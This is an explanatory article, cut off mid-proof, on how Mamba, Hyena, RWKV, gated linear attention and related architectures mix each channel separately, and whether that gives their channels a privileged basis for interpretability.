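# Channels in Mamba, Hyena and RWKV: what mixing each channel separately does to a model's units

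## What is a channel, and when does it count as a privileged unit?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. A preprocessing step splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network gives each token a list of numbers called its activation vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and the model computes its prediction from the final ones. A channel is one coordinate of the activation vector, taken across all positions in the text. For example, channel 300 is the 300th number at the first token, the 300th at the second, and so on.

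Most large language models are Transformers, which use attention to move information between tokens. Mamba, Hyena, RWKV and gated linear attention are alternatives to standard attention. In these, each channel or small group of channels has its own recurrence (a running memory that the model updates token by token), convolution (a weighted sum over earlier tokens) or decay (a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks old content at every step). A channel with its own memory looks like a natural part of the model that one could study alone, but it could also be an arbitrary axis in a space where any other set of axes would work just as well.

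### Mixing across positions and mixing across channels

Layers exchange information through the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it for a Transformer as a running sum:

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

Here r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the residual stream after layer i, a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of attention, and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of the layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention does the sequence mixing, which means it moves information between positions. The MLP is a small network that combines channels at each position separately.

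Mamba does both jobs in one block. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared a Mamba model of 130 million parameters with Pythia-160M, a Transformer of similar size. Both have a residual stream 768 channels wide, but Mamba has 24 blocks and Pythia has 12 layers.

Inside a Mamba block, a full matrix (one in which every output can depend on every input) first expands the 768 numbers to a wider inner vector. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, doubled the width, giving 1,536 inner channels in the small model. A short convolution over neighbouring tokens and then the recurrence process each inner channel separately along the text. The block multiplies the result by a gate, coordinate by coordinate. A second full matrix shrinks it back to 768 numbers, which are added to the residual stream. Channel-by-channel processing therefore happens only between the two matrices. Even there,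 the channels are not fully separate, because the numbers that control how each channel writes to its memory and reads from it also depend on the other channels.

### Residual-stream channels, inner channels, heads and state modes

The literature uses "channel" loosely, and four different units are easy to confuse.

| Unit | What it is | Number in a small model |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream channel | A coordinate of the vector that passes from layer to layer | 768 in Mamba-130M |
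| Inner channel | A coordinate of the wider vector inside a block, on which the recurrence or convolution acts | 1,536 per layer in Mamba-130M |
| Head | A group of inner channels that share some of their sequence-mixing parameters | 24 per layer in Mamba-2 130M |
| State mode | One of the several numbers that a single Mamba channel stores as its memory, each with its own decay | 16 per inner channel in Mamba-130M |

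By this count one layer of the small Mamba carries 1,536 × 16 = 24,576 memory numbers from each token to the next.

Heads matter mainly in Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba that Dao and Gu (2024) introduced in *Transformers are SSMs*. They generally gave each head 64 or 128 inner channels, whereas every inner channel in the original Mamba is in effect its own head. A single decay multiplies the whole memory of a Mamba-2 head (*Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, 2025), while the state modes of the original Mamba fade independently. The channels within a Mamba-2 head therefore hold different contents that fade at the same rate, which leaves far fewer units with their own decay. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) count 5,120 inner channels per layer in the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and 80 heads per layer in the 2.7-billion-parameter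 Mamba-2. They use the channel as the unit of analysis in Mamba and the head in Mamba-2.

Even careful sources blur these levels. Gu and Dao use the letter D for both the width of the residual stream and the number of channels the recurrence acts on. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) lists "one decay rate per channel" for Mamba, although Gu and Dao's algorithm stores one rate for each state mode of each channel. It is hard to check a claim that a channel is "slow" without knowing which of these units it refers to.

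### A privileged basis in two dimensions

A basis is a set of coordinate axes. It is privileged when the architecture or training makes its axes different from other directions in the same space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) typically reserve the word "neuron" for an axis of a privileged basis.

Two dimensions are enough to see the idea. Suppose that one layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W to produce a vector of two numbers, and that the next layer multiplies this vector by a matrix V. The output is VWx. Now rotate the two-number vector by 45 degrees, using a rotation matrix R, and build the reverse rotation Rᵀ into the next layer:

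(VRᵀ)(RW)x = VWx

Both coordinates have changed, but the output is the same, so the two original axes were not special. Studying "coordinate 1" of this vector would mean studying an arbitrary direction. Elhage and colleagues make the same argument with any invertible matrix M and its inverse. Rotations are convenient because they preserve lengths.

If an activation function such as ReLU acts on each coordinate separately between the two matrices, the matrices can no longer cancel every rotation. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that, in two or more dimensions, a fixed function that acts identically on every coordinate commutes with all rotations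 only if it is linear, which here means multiplication by one constant.

Reordering the coordinates, however, is still harmless. A privileged basis makes the axes special, but their numbering is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect channel 300 in one training run to match channel 300 in another.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) extends the term "privileged" beyond the effects of activation functions to those of any function that makes some directions unequal to others. Multiplying one coordinate by 0.9 and another by 0.5 at every step is a linear operation, but it still treats the axes unequally. Separate decays therefore make the channels of Mamba and RWKV candidates for privileged units. A privileged basis need not be the only one that works. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concludes that the basis of a representation matters,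 but that a network can reach the same accuracy with different bases.

### Four tests

People call a channel special on four different grounds, and each calls for its own test.

- **Architectural:** can one rotate the axes and adjust the neighbouring weights without changing what the model computes? If so, the channel fails.
- **Statistical:** do activations look unusual along the axes, compared with random directions in the same space?
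- **Causal:** does removing or overwriting the channel have a specific effect on the model's behaviour?
- **Semantic:** does the channel stand for one concept?

Channels can pass one of these tests and fail another. The best-documented example is the residual stream of a Transformer. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream in a 200-million-parameter model whose normalisation step treats all directions alike. The model's prediction error barely changed from about 3.02 nats (units based on natural logarithms), so the 1,280 residual-stream channels are arbitrary by the architectural test.

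The statistical test gave the opposite result. It used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, which equals 3 for a Gaussian. If features of the input lay along random directions, each would spread over all the coordinates, and the coordinates of an activation vector would look like draws from a Gaussian. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations. A few residual-stream channels, called outlier channels, carried extreme values. High kurtosis is evidence that the axes are privileged, but a value of 3 does not prove that they are ordinary.

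Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected that these unusual statistics come from Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each weight's update by a running record of that weight's own gradients. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter Transformer on children's stories with two algorithms. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) climbed past 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent, whose updates rotate along with the axes. Stochastic gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Singh found a related effect in attention, using two copies of a Transformer that differed only by rotations within the heads. The copies stopped being equivalent at the first Adam step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores differed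 by 56%. Unusual statistics along an axis can therefore come from the training algorithm, even when the architecture treats that axis like any other direction.

Even in an untrained network with random weights, channels pass the architectural test wherever a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, though they don't represent anything. Elhage and colleagues say that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with the axes but doesn't guarantee that they will. This encouragement does seem to have practical effects. Arora and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units that could account for its choice between singular and plural verbs. Sets drawn from the MLP's inner activations, just after the coordinate-wise function, were about 100 times smaller than sets drawn from the MLP's output, which has passed through a full matrix. Arora and colleagues suggest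 that the privileged basis may explain the difference.

### What ablation can establish

The causal test uses ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Zero ablation sets the component to zero, which is simple but may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Mean ablation replaces the component with its average over a dataset.

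Deleting any channels can be expected to do some damage, so the effect of a deletion has to be compared with that of others. Jiang and Zhang selected the inner channels of Mamba-130M whose step size (the number that sets how strongly a token overwrites the memory) rises at the marker that opens a text. Silencing them raised the error on the first eight tokens by 3.76 nats more than silencing the same number of random channels did. The effect is specific to the selected group, but that group contains roughly a fifth of all the inner channels, so the result is little evidence about any one of them. In Mamba-2 the same procedure gave an ambiguous result even for groups, because silencing a second set of heads, which shared only 13 of 254 members with the first, did at least as much damage.

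Ablation has a deeper limit, which Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. It disables a unit in a network that developed with that unit present, so it cannot show whether a network that never had such a unit would have done worse.

### One channel, one concept?

Researchers have disagreed longest about the semantic test. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated single units of image classifiers with those that most strongly activated random directions. The random directions looked just as meaningful. *Network Dissection* (2017) reached the opposite conclusion by counting the distinct concepts that had a matching unit. Randomly rotating one layer of the image network AlexNet reduced this count by 80%, although the rest of the network could undo the rotation and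 compute exactly what it had before. The count is the better evidence, because a few top images can make almost any direction look coherent.

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon, with some interference between them. Five directions cannot all lie on two axes, so superposition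 makes polysemantic units unavoidable. A unit can also be polysemantic without superposition if the features lie at an angle to the axes.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to recover those off-axis directions. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions dᵢ from a large learned dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ),  x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

A dictionary feature is a direction dᵢ together with its activation fᵢ. The dictionary is trained to approximate the model's activation vector as the sum of the fᵢdᵢ, with a penalty on the total of the fᵢ that drives most of them to zero on any given token. Wang and colleagues used dictionaries of 24,576 features for the 768-channel residual streams of Mamba and Pythia, or 32 for every channel.

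*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, reports evidence that SAE features are not just individual neurons. For 82% of the features, no MLP neuron had a correlation above 0.3, and randomly chosen neurons were much harder to interpret than randomly chosen features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) complicate that result in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, which compares neurons with the features of transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that imitate an MLP's input-output behaviour. Neurons were about as readable as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably less readable across the full range. The history with images suggests caution about claims based only on top examples. All of this evidence concerns Transformer MLPs, and Wang and colleagues remark that Mamba has hardly any counterpart to MLP neurons, even though its blocks do apply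 an activation function to each inner channel.

A unit with a clear meaning is not necessarily important. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selectively units in image classifiers responded to a single class and then ablated them. Selectivity poorly predicted how much the ablation hurt performance. In the early layers, more selective units tended to matter less, and in the later layers there was no relationship.

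## How do Mamba, Hyena, RWKV and gated linear attention mix tokens channel by channel?

The equations below give the exact operations on each channel, which determine whether it passes the architectural test. In them, t is a position in the text and square brackets hold a coordinate, so xₜ[d] is channel d of the vector x at token t. A quantity with d in its brackets has a separate value for each channel, and a quantity without d is the same for all channels.

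### The steps of a Mamba block

Mamba grew out of S4, an earlier state space model. These models pass a signal through a small linear memory, which decays a little at every step, takes in the new input and produces an output. An S4 layer with many channels consists of independent copies of this system, one per channel, as Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) point out in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*. Each copy has its own fixed parameters. Gu and Dao made most of these parameters depend on the text so that the model could keep some tokens in memory and ignore others, but this meant the channels were no longer independent.

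A block starts from uₜ, the residual-stream vector at token t after normalisation, and takes six steps.

1. Two full matrices expand uₜ into two inner vectors, pₜ for the main branch and zₜ for the gate:

   pₜ = Wᵖuₜ,  zₜ = Wᶻuₜ

2. A short convolution mixes each inner channel with its own values at the last few tokens, using learned weights c. The activation function SiLU follows, which multiplies a number a by σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ):

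   xₜ[d] = SiLU(Σₛ c[d,s] · pₜ₋ₛ[d])

3. The block computes the numbers that control the memory. F is a matrix that squeezes xₜ into a few numbers, E expands them again, and b is a learned offset. Softplus, which is ln(1 + eᵃ), keeps the step size Δ positive:

   Δₜ[d] = softplus(b[d] + (EFxₜ)[d]),  Bₜ = Wᴮxₜ,  Cₜ = Wᶜxₜ

4. The scan updates the memory h, which has one entry for each state mode n of each channel d. A is a table of learned negative numbers:

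   hₜ[d,n] = exp(Δₜ[d] · A[d,n]) · hₜ₋₁[d,n] + Δₜ[d] · Bₜ[n] · xₜ[d]

5. C reads the memory out, and a skip term adds a multiple D of the current input:

   yₜ[d] = Σₙ Cₜ[n] · hₜ[d,n] + D[d] · xₜ[d]

6. The gate multiplies the result coordinate by coordinate (⊙), and a full matrix returns it to the width of the residual stream:

   outₜ = Wᵒ(yₜ ⊙ SiLU(zₜ))

The step size appears twice in the scan. A large Δ shrinks the old memory towards zero and gives the new token a large weight. A Δ near zero leaves the memory almost as it was. Gu and Dao show that this generalises the gates of older recurrent networks. Take a channel with one state mode, A = −1 and B = 1, and let a be the number inside softplus. The decay is then exp(−softplus(a)), which equals 1 − σ(a), and the scan becomes

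hₜ = (1 − g) · hₜ₋₁ + g · xₜ,  with g = σ(a)

so the memory is a running average and g is the share of the newest token. This identity needs the exact write term from their derivation, (exp(ΔA) − 1)B/A. The simpler ΔB in step 4, which Ali and colleagues use, is nearly the same when ΔA is small.

### What Mamba's channels have in common

The memory of channel d holds only past values of x[d], but the numbers that control this memory are less separate.

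In Mamba, B and C don't depend on the channel index d, so at each token every channel in the layer writes to its 16 state modes in the same proportions and reads them with the same weights. In S4, each channel had its own B and C, so Mamba's channels are less independent than S4's in this respect.

Each channel has its own step size, but the step sizes don't respond to the text fully independently. Gu and Dao first defined the text-dependent part as a single number copied to all channels, because if a token should be ignored, every channel should ignore it. They then generalised this to the product EF. *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists the middle width of this product as one sixteenth of the model width, which is 48 for the small Mamba. The 1,536 step sizes in a layer therefore depend on the text through only 48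 numbers. Each channel also adds its own fixed offset b[d].

The effect of ablating a channel depends on where it is set to zero, because Δ, B and C all depend on the whole vector xₜ. Setting channel 300 of x to zero before step 3 also changes B, C and the step sizes of all the other channels, whereas doing the same to y after step 5 leaves the other channels of that layer unchanged.

The same coupling requires extra communication when engineers split one layer between two GPUs. Each GPU can run the scan for its half of the channels independently, but the GPUs must first exchange results so that both can compute Δ, B and C. According to *Transformers are SSMs*, each block therefore needs two rounds of communication, while a Transformer's attention or MLP block needs one.

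### From step size to half-life

If the step size stays constant, the scan multiplies old content by exp(ΔA) at every token. The content reaches half its size after

t½ = ln 2 / (Δ · |A|)

tokens. Gu and Dao choose the offsets b so that the step sizes start out spread evenly between 0.001 and 0.1. The entries of A start at −1 for the first state mode, −2 for the next, and so on, which gives −16 for the last of 16 modes. The half-lives at the start of training follow from the formula.

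| | Δ = 0.001 | Δ = 0.01 | Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mode (A = −1) | 693 tokens | 69 tokens | 7 tokens |
| Last mode (A = −16) | 43 tokens | 4.3 tokens | 0.4 tokens |

Before training, half-lives differ by a factor of up to 100 between channels and by a factor of 16 between the modes of one channel. Even with a constant step size, a channel has 16 half-lives, one for each mode, and how much each one matters depends on C, which changes from token to token.

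In a running model, the step size also changes from token to token, so content halves once the sum of the step sizes since it entered, multiplied by |A|, reaches ln 2 (about 0.69). A channel with A = −1 and a step size of 0.001 at most tokens would hold content for hundreds of tokens, but a single token with a step size of 5 would multiply everything in its memory by exp(−5), which is less than 0.01. If a channel sometimes resets like this, a half-life calculated from its average step size can badly overstate how long it retains content. Training also moves A and b away from their starting values, so the table doesn't show how long a trained channel retains content.

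### One attention-like matrix per channel

The scan is linear in x once the control numbers are known, so one can write each output as a weighted sum of past inputs. Ali and colleagues do this by starting from an empty memory and substituting each step into the next. With the channel and mode indices left out, the first two steps are

h₁ = Δ₁B₁x₁

h₂ = exp(Δ₂A) · Δ₁B₁x₁ + Δ₂B₂x₂

After t steps, and leaving the skip term aside, the output of channel d is the sum over all tokens j up to t of M(t,j) · xⱼ[d]. The weight of token j is

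M(t,j) = Σₙ Cₜ[n] · Bⱼ[n] · exp(A[d,n] · (Δⱼ₊₁[d] + … + Δₜ[d])) · Δⱼ[d]

These weights form a matrix with one row per output and one column per input. Like a Transformer's attention matrix, it determines how much each earlier token contributes to each output. For a channel with one mode, A = −1, B = C = 1 and a constant step size of 0.1, the first three rows are as follows.

| | Weight of token 1 | Weight of token 2 | Weight of token 3 |
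|---|---|---|---|
| Output at token 1 | 0.100 | | |
| Output at token 2 | 0.090 | 0.100 | |
| Output at token 3 | 0.082 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

If the step size at token 3 rises to 5, the first two weights in the last row drop below 0.001 and the third rises to 5. Unlike a Transformer's softmax attention weights, these weights don't have to add up to one, and they can be negative because B and C can be.

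A Transformer has one attention matrix per head, whereas Mamba has one per channel, and each is a sum of one matrix per state mode. The small Mamba therefore has 1,536 matrices in every layer, or 16 times as many if the modes are counted separately. Ali and colleagues compare a small vision Mamba with 384 channels to a similar Transformer with three heads. They put the usual ratio of Mamba's matrices to a Transformer's at roughly 100 times the number of modes.

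The matrices vary less across channels than their number suggests. In the formula for M, the product Cₜ[n] · Bⱼ[n] does not depend on the channel d, so all channels in a layer start from the same 16 patterns of token-to-token weights. A channel can only reweight these patterns through its own A and Δ. Two channels with similar decays and step sizes therefore have similar matrices, even if their contents are unrelated.

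Ali and colleagues use the matrices to map which parts of an input influenced a prediction. Their simpler method first averages the matrices over all channels of a layer, so its maps show which tokens mattered but not which channels carried the influence.

### Hyena: one long filter per channel

Hyena, which Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Hyena Hierarchy*, has no running memory. Each channel has one or more filters as long as the text. A filter is a list of weights, with one weight for every possible distance between two tokens. Convolving a signal z with a filter f means taking the weighted sum

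(f ∗ z)ₜ[d] = Σₛ f[d,s] · zₜ₋ₛ[d]

over all distances s from 0 back to the start of the text.

A Hyena layer of order N begins with a full matrix that turns its input into N + 1 vectors: a value v and N gates, g¹ to gᴺ. A short convolution then runs over each channel of these vectors, much as in Mamba. After that the layer alternates between long convolutions and gates. It sets z¹ = v and repeats

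zⁿ⁺¹ₜ[d] = gⁿₜ[d] · (fⁿ ∗ zⁿ)ₜ[d]

for n from 1 to N. The last z is the output. An order-2 layer thus filters the value, multiplies it by the first gate, filters the product and multiplies it by the second gate. All of these operations keep the channels apart.

Storing a separate weight for every channel and distance would take a huge number of parameters when texts are long. Instead, a small network takes an encoding of the distance s and returns one number for each channel and each filter. The layer multiplies these numbers by a window that shrinks with distance:

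f[d,s] = (exp(−a[d] · s) + c) · network(s)[d]

The rate a[d] varies across channels, which encourages filters of different lengths. The small constant c keeps the weights on distant tokens from decaying to zero. Poli and colleagues use sine functions inside the network so that a filter can change quickly from one distance to the next.

The rate a[d] resembles a Mamba decay, but its half-life, ln 2 / a[d], describes only the window. The network can make a filter large at a distance of 200 tokens and small at 20, which a single decaying memory cannot do. All channels share this network, so although each channel has its own filter, the filters have most of their parameters in common.

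A Hyena filter is the same for every input. Only the gates respond to the input, and each gate acts at one position at a time. Gu and Dao argue that gates therefore cannot adapt to varying distances between relevant tokens. They tested this with selective copying, a task in which a model has to reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among filler. A Mamba block with its usual scan reached 99.8% accuracy, and the same block with Hyena's filters in place of the scan reached 28.4%. Both versions mix each channel separately, so the difference is evidence for making the mixing depend on the input, but it doesn't show whether separate channels help or hurt.

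### RWKV-4: one fixed decay per channel

RWKV is a family of recurrent language models. *RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) describes the version now known as RWKV-4, in which each channel has one decay that stays the same for every text.

A layer begins with a token shift, which blends each coordinate of its input with the same coordinate at the previous token:

x̃ₜ[d] = μ[d] · xₜ[d] + (1 − μ[d]) · xₜ₋₁[d]

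RWKV blends each channel of the current token with the same channel of the previous token before any matrix multiplication, so the learned blending weights μ act on channels of the normalised residual stream. Three full matrices then produce a key k, a value v and a "receptance" r, each from its own blend. Mamba, by contrast, applies its channel-by-channel operations only to inner channels.

The recurrence keeps two running sums for each inner channel, with a non-negative decay rate w[d]:

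Pₜ[d] = exp(−w[d]) · Pₜ₋₁[d] + exp(kₜ[d]) · vₜ[d]

Qₜ[d] = exp(−w[d]) · Qₜ₋₁[d] + exp(kₜ[d])

Its output is their ratio, after adding the current token with an extra learned bonus u[d]:

yₜ[d] = (Pₜ₋₁[d] + exp(u[d] + kₜ[d]) · vₜ[d]) / (Qₜ₋₁[d] + exp(u[d] + kₜ[d]))

This makes y[d] a weighted average of all the values that channel d has received so far. The key sets a token's initial weight, which then halves every ln 2 / w[d] tokens. Finally, the layer multiplies y by σ(r), coordinate by coordinate, and applies an output matrix.

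A token can keep its influence for a long time even when the half-life is short, because the output is an average, which depends on the token's weight relative to those of later tokens. A token whose key is 7 higher than the later ones starts with about 1,100 times their weight, so about ten half-lives pass before one new token has as much influence.

Of the designs here, RWKV-4 comes closest to fully separate channels. Each channel has its own decay, bonus, key and value, and channels share nothing in the recurrence. But full matrices compute the keys and values from the layer's input, so every coordinate of that input can affect what enters each channel's memory.

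### RWKV-5, RWKV-6 and gated linear attention: one decay per key channel

Two running sums per channel hold little information. Later versions of RWKV and gated linear attention (GLA) give every head a matrix as its memory. They build on linear attention, in which each token produces a key, a value and a query. The key works as a label under which the model stores the value, and a later query retrieves the values whose keys resemble it. In GLA, a head's memory S follows

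Sₜ[i,j] = αₜ[i] · Sₜ₋₁[i,j] + kₜ[i] · vₜ[j]

oₜ[j] = Σᵢ qₜ[i] · Sₜ[i,j]

where i is a key channel (a coordinate of the key), j is a value channel, and o is the output. Without the factor α, this is plain linear attention, which never forgets anything. With it, each key channel has a decay of its own. All entries in row i fade at the same rate, whichever value channel they belong to.

Yang and colleagues compute the decays from the current input x:

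αₜ[i] = σ((xₜW¹W²)[i] + b[i])^(1/16)

The two matrices share an inner dimension of only 16, so their product is low-rank, much like the one behind Mamba's step size. The exponent slows forgetting. Without it, a sigmoid value of 0.5 would halve a row at every token, but the sixteenth root of 0.5, about 0.96, halves the row every 16 tokens.

*Eagle and Finch* (Peng, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) presents two versions of RWKV with almost the same memory. In RWKV-5, or Eagle, the decay of each key channel is a constant, exp(−exp(ω[i])), which always lies between 0 and 1. In RWKV-6, or Finch, a low-rank network adjusts ω at every token, so the decays depend on the text, as they do in GLA. Both versions keep the bonus for the current token, now with one value per key channel.

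These equations have the same form as Mamba's scan, with B as the key, C as the query and x as the value. A value channel in GLA matches an inner channel in Mamba, and a key channel matches a state mode. *Transformers are SSMs* develops this correspondence in detail. Papers on both designs describe decay as "per channel", but in GLA this means per key channel, and all value channels in a head share the same set of decays.

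In a GLA head, therefore, only key channels can be slow or fast. Each value channel stores one number per key channel. These numbers fade at different rates, and all value channels in the head share the same set of rates.

Yang and colleagues also tried giving value channels decays of their own, but in preliminary experiments this brought only marginal improvements.

### Mamba-2: one decay per head

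Mamba-2 simplifies the decay further. For all inner channels d and all modes n within one head, the scan is

hₜ[d,n] = exp(Δₜ · A) · hₜ₋₁[d,n] + Δₜ · Bₜ[n] · xₜ[d]

This is Mamba's scan without the brackets after Δ and A. By default, all heads in a layer share B and C, so they differ only in their contents and decay rates.

Unrolling this scan shows how much variety disappears. The decay no longer depends on n, so it moves out of the sum over modes:

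M(t,j) = (Σₙ Cₜ[n] · Bⱼ[n]) · exp(A · (Δⱼ₊₁ + … + Δₜ)) · Δⱼ

In Mamba-2, all channels in a head combine the tokens in the same proportions, so each head has one attention-like matrix. The 130-million-parameter model has 24 matrices per layer, instead of the 1,536 it would have with one per channel.

Mamba-2 switched to a single decay per head for speed. GPUs have special units for multiplying matrices, and Yang and colleagues note that on an A100, a widely used GPU, these can be about 16 times as fast as the ordinary units. Mamba can't use them because its channels have separate decays, but a model with one decay per head can. *Transformers are SSMs* reports that the new algorithm runs two to eight times as fast as Mamba's optimised scan and allows memories at least eight times as large. GLA's decay per key channel is a compromise that is more flexible than Mamba-2's and still suits the hardware.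 Because engineers merged decays for speed, the history of these designs is weak evidence about whether individual channels benefit from separate decays.

Mamba-2 also calculates Δ, B and C directly from the block's input u instead of from the inner vector x, so zeroing a channel of x no longer changes the Δ, B and C used by the other channels in that layer. But it adds a normalisation step just before the output matrix, which links channels in a different way by rescaling whole groups of them by a common factor.

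### Kimi Delta Attention and RWKV-7: decay plus correction

Decay removes everything in a row of the memory, including values that are still useful. The delta rule is more precise. It looks up the value the memory returns for the current key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, combine this rule with a decay per key channel in a module called Kimi Delta Attention. An update has three steps, which *SWGDN* (2026) gives in an equivalent matrix form:

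S̄[i,j] = αₜ[i] · Sₜ₋₁[i,j]

eₜ[j] = vₜ[j] − Σₘ kₜ[m] · S̄[m,j]

Sₜ[i,j] = S̄[i,j] + βₜ · kₜ[i] · eₜ[j]

Here S̄ is the memory after decay, and the error e is the new value minus the value retrieved from memory. The correction strength β is one number per head. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that if all key channels have the same decay, the module reduces to Gated DeltaNet, an earlier design with one decay per head.

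The sum over m makes the error depend on all key channels, and the update then spreads that error over all of them. In every design described before this one, each entry of the memory depends only on its own past and on the new token.

For example, suppose a head has two key channels and one value channel, and its memory holds 2 in the first row and 0 in the second. With decays of 0.9 and 0.5, the rows become 1.8 and 0. The next token has the key (0.6, 0.8), the value 0 and β = 1. In GLA the memory would stay at (1.8, 0), because a value of 0 adds nothing. Under the delta rule, the memory returns 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08 for this key, so the error is −1.08 and the update adds −1.08 × (0.6, 0.8). The rows now hold about 1.15 and −0.86. The second row was empty before the update, so its new content is derived from what the first row held.

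Each key channel in Kimi Delta Attention therefore has its own decay, but its memory no longer evolves independently of the other key channels. Its half-life describes how fast an entry would fade without corrections. Value channels remain separate within the recurrence, because the update to column j involves no other column.

RWKV-7 goes further in the same direction. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, use separate keys for removing old content (κ) and adding new content (k̃), and they give each key channel its own correction strength a[i]:

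Sₜ[i,j] = wₜ[i] · Sₜ₋₁[i,j] − aₜ[i] · κₜ[i] · Σₘ κₜ[m] · Sₜ₋₁[m,j] + k̃ₜ[i] · vₜ[j]

The formula for the decay w restricts it to between about 0.55 and 1 to keep training stable. The paper describes the vector a as letting each key channel vary independently. This is true of the strength of the correction, but the sum over m still makes every row depend on the others.

RWKV-7 mixes key channels in its memory update so that it can compute more functions. Recurrences whose memory entries never interact can compute only functions in TC⁰, a class that covers what circuits of fixed depth can do. Peng and colleagues prove that RWKV-7 can recognise every regular language (any pattern that a machine with finitely many states can check) with a constant number of layers, and their proof relies on the mixing. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, recognising every regular language is beyond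 TC⁰.

Large models also use a separate decay for each key channel. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as essentially a scaled-up version of the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear. Newer proposals add more per-channel values. For example, *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) also gives each key channel its own readout weight and its own rate of taking in new content.

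### The designs side by side

The table covers only sequence mixing. In all of these designs, full matrices before and after this stage combine the channels.

| Design | Separate for each channel | One per head | Common to the whole layer | Decay or filter depends on the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Short convolution, step size, skip weight; a decay for each state mode | Each channel is its own head | B and C | Yes |
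| Hyena | Short convolution, long filters, window rate | No heads | The network that generates the filters | No |
| RWKV-4 | Decay, bonus, key, value | Each channel is its own head | Nothing in the recurrence | No |
| RWKV-5 | Decay and bonus for each key channel | Matrix memory; all value channels use the same decays | Nothing in the recurrence | No |
| RWKV-6 | Decay and bonus for each key channel | Matrix memory; all value channels use the same decays | Low-rank network behind the decays | Yes |
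| GLA | Decay for each key channel | Matrix memory; all value channels use the same decays | Low-rank network behind the decays | Yes |
| Mamba-2 | Short convolution | Step size and decay | B and C, by default | Yes |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Decay for each key channel | Correction strength; the correction mixes key channels | Nothing in the recurrence | Yes |
| RWKV-7 | Decay and correction strength for each key channel | Matrix memory; the correction mixes key channels | Low-rank networks behind the decays and corrections | Yes |

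## Does giving each channel its own operator fix the axes?

A channel's operator is everything that sequence mixing does to that channel. For a given text, it is a matrix of token-to-token weights, like the matrix M of a Mamba channel. Different operators fix the channels' axes, because only channels with the same operator can be rotated among themselves without changing what the layer computes.

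### The commutation argument

Write z[i] for the values of channel i over the whole text and Tᵢ for its operator, so that the layer turns z[i] into Tᵢz[i]. A rotation R replaces channel i, at every token, with the mixture Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ z[j]. If the rotation comes before the mixing, output i is

Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ Tᵢ z[j]

and if it comes afterwards, output i is

Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ Tⱼ z[j]

Building the reverse rotation into the next matrix restores the original result only if these two sums agree for every input. Now send a signal through channel j alone and leave the other channels at zero. One term of each sum survives, and the sums agree only if

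Rᵢⱼ (Tᵢ − Tⱼ) = 0

for every pair of channels. A rotation can therefore mix channels i and j only if their operators are identical.

Suppose the rotated channels are given new operators T′ᵢ. The same steps then give Rᵢⱼ (T′ᵢ − Tⱼ) = 0. If the original operators all differ, T′ᵢ can equal only one of them, so each row of R has a single non-zero entry and R can only reorder channels and flip their signs. The proof doesn't use the fact that R preserves lengths, so it also holds for any invertible matrix, except that the matrix can rescale channels too. Below, "fixed axes" means fixed up to order, sign and scale.

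Two channels with decays of 0.5 and 0.9 show what goes wrong otherwise. After n steps the channels retain 0.5ⁿ and 0.9ⁿ of their content. Rotate the axes by 45 degrees, and each new axis keeps

(0.9ⁿ + 0.5ⁿ) / 2

of its own content and leaks

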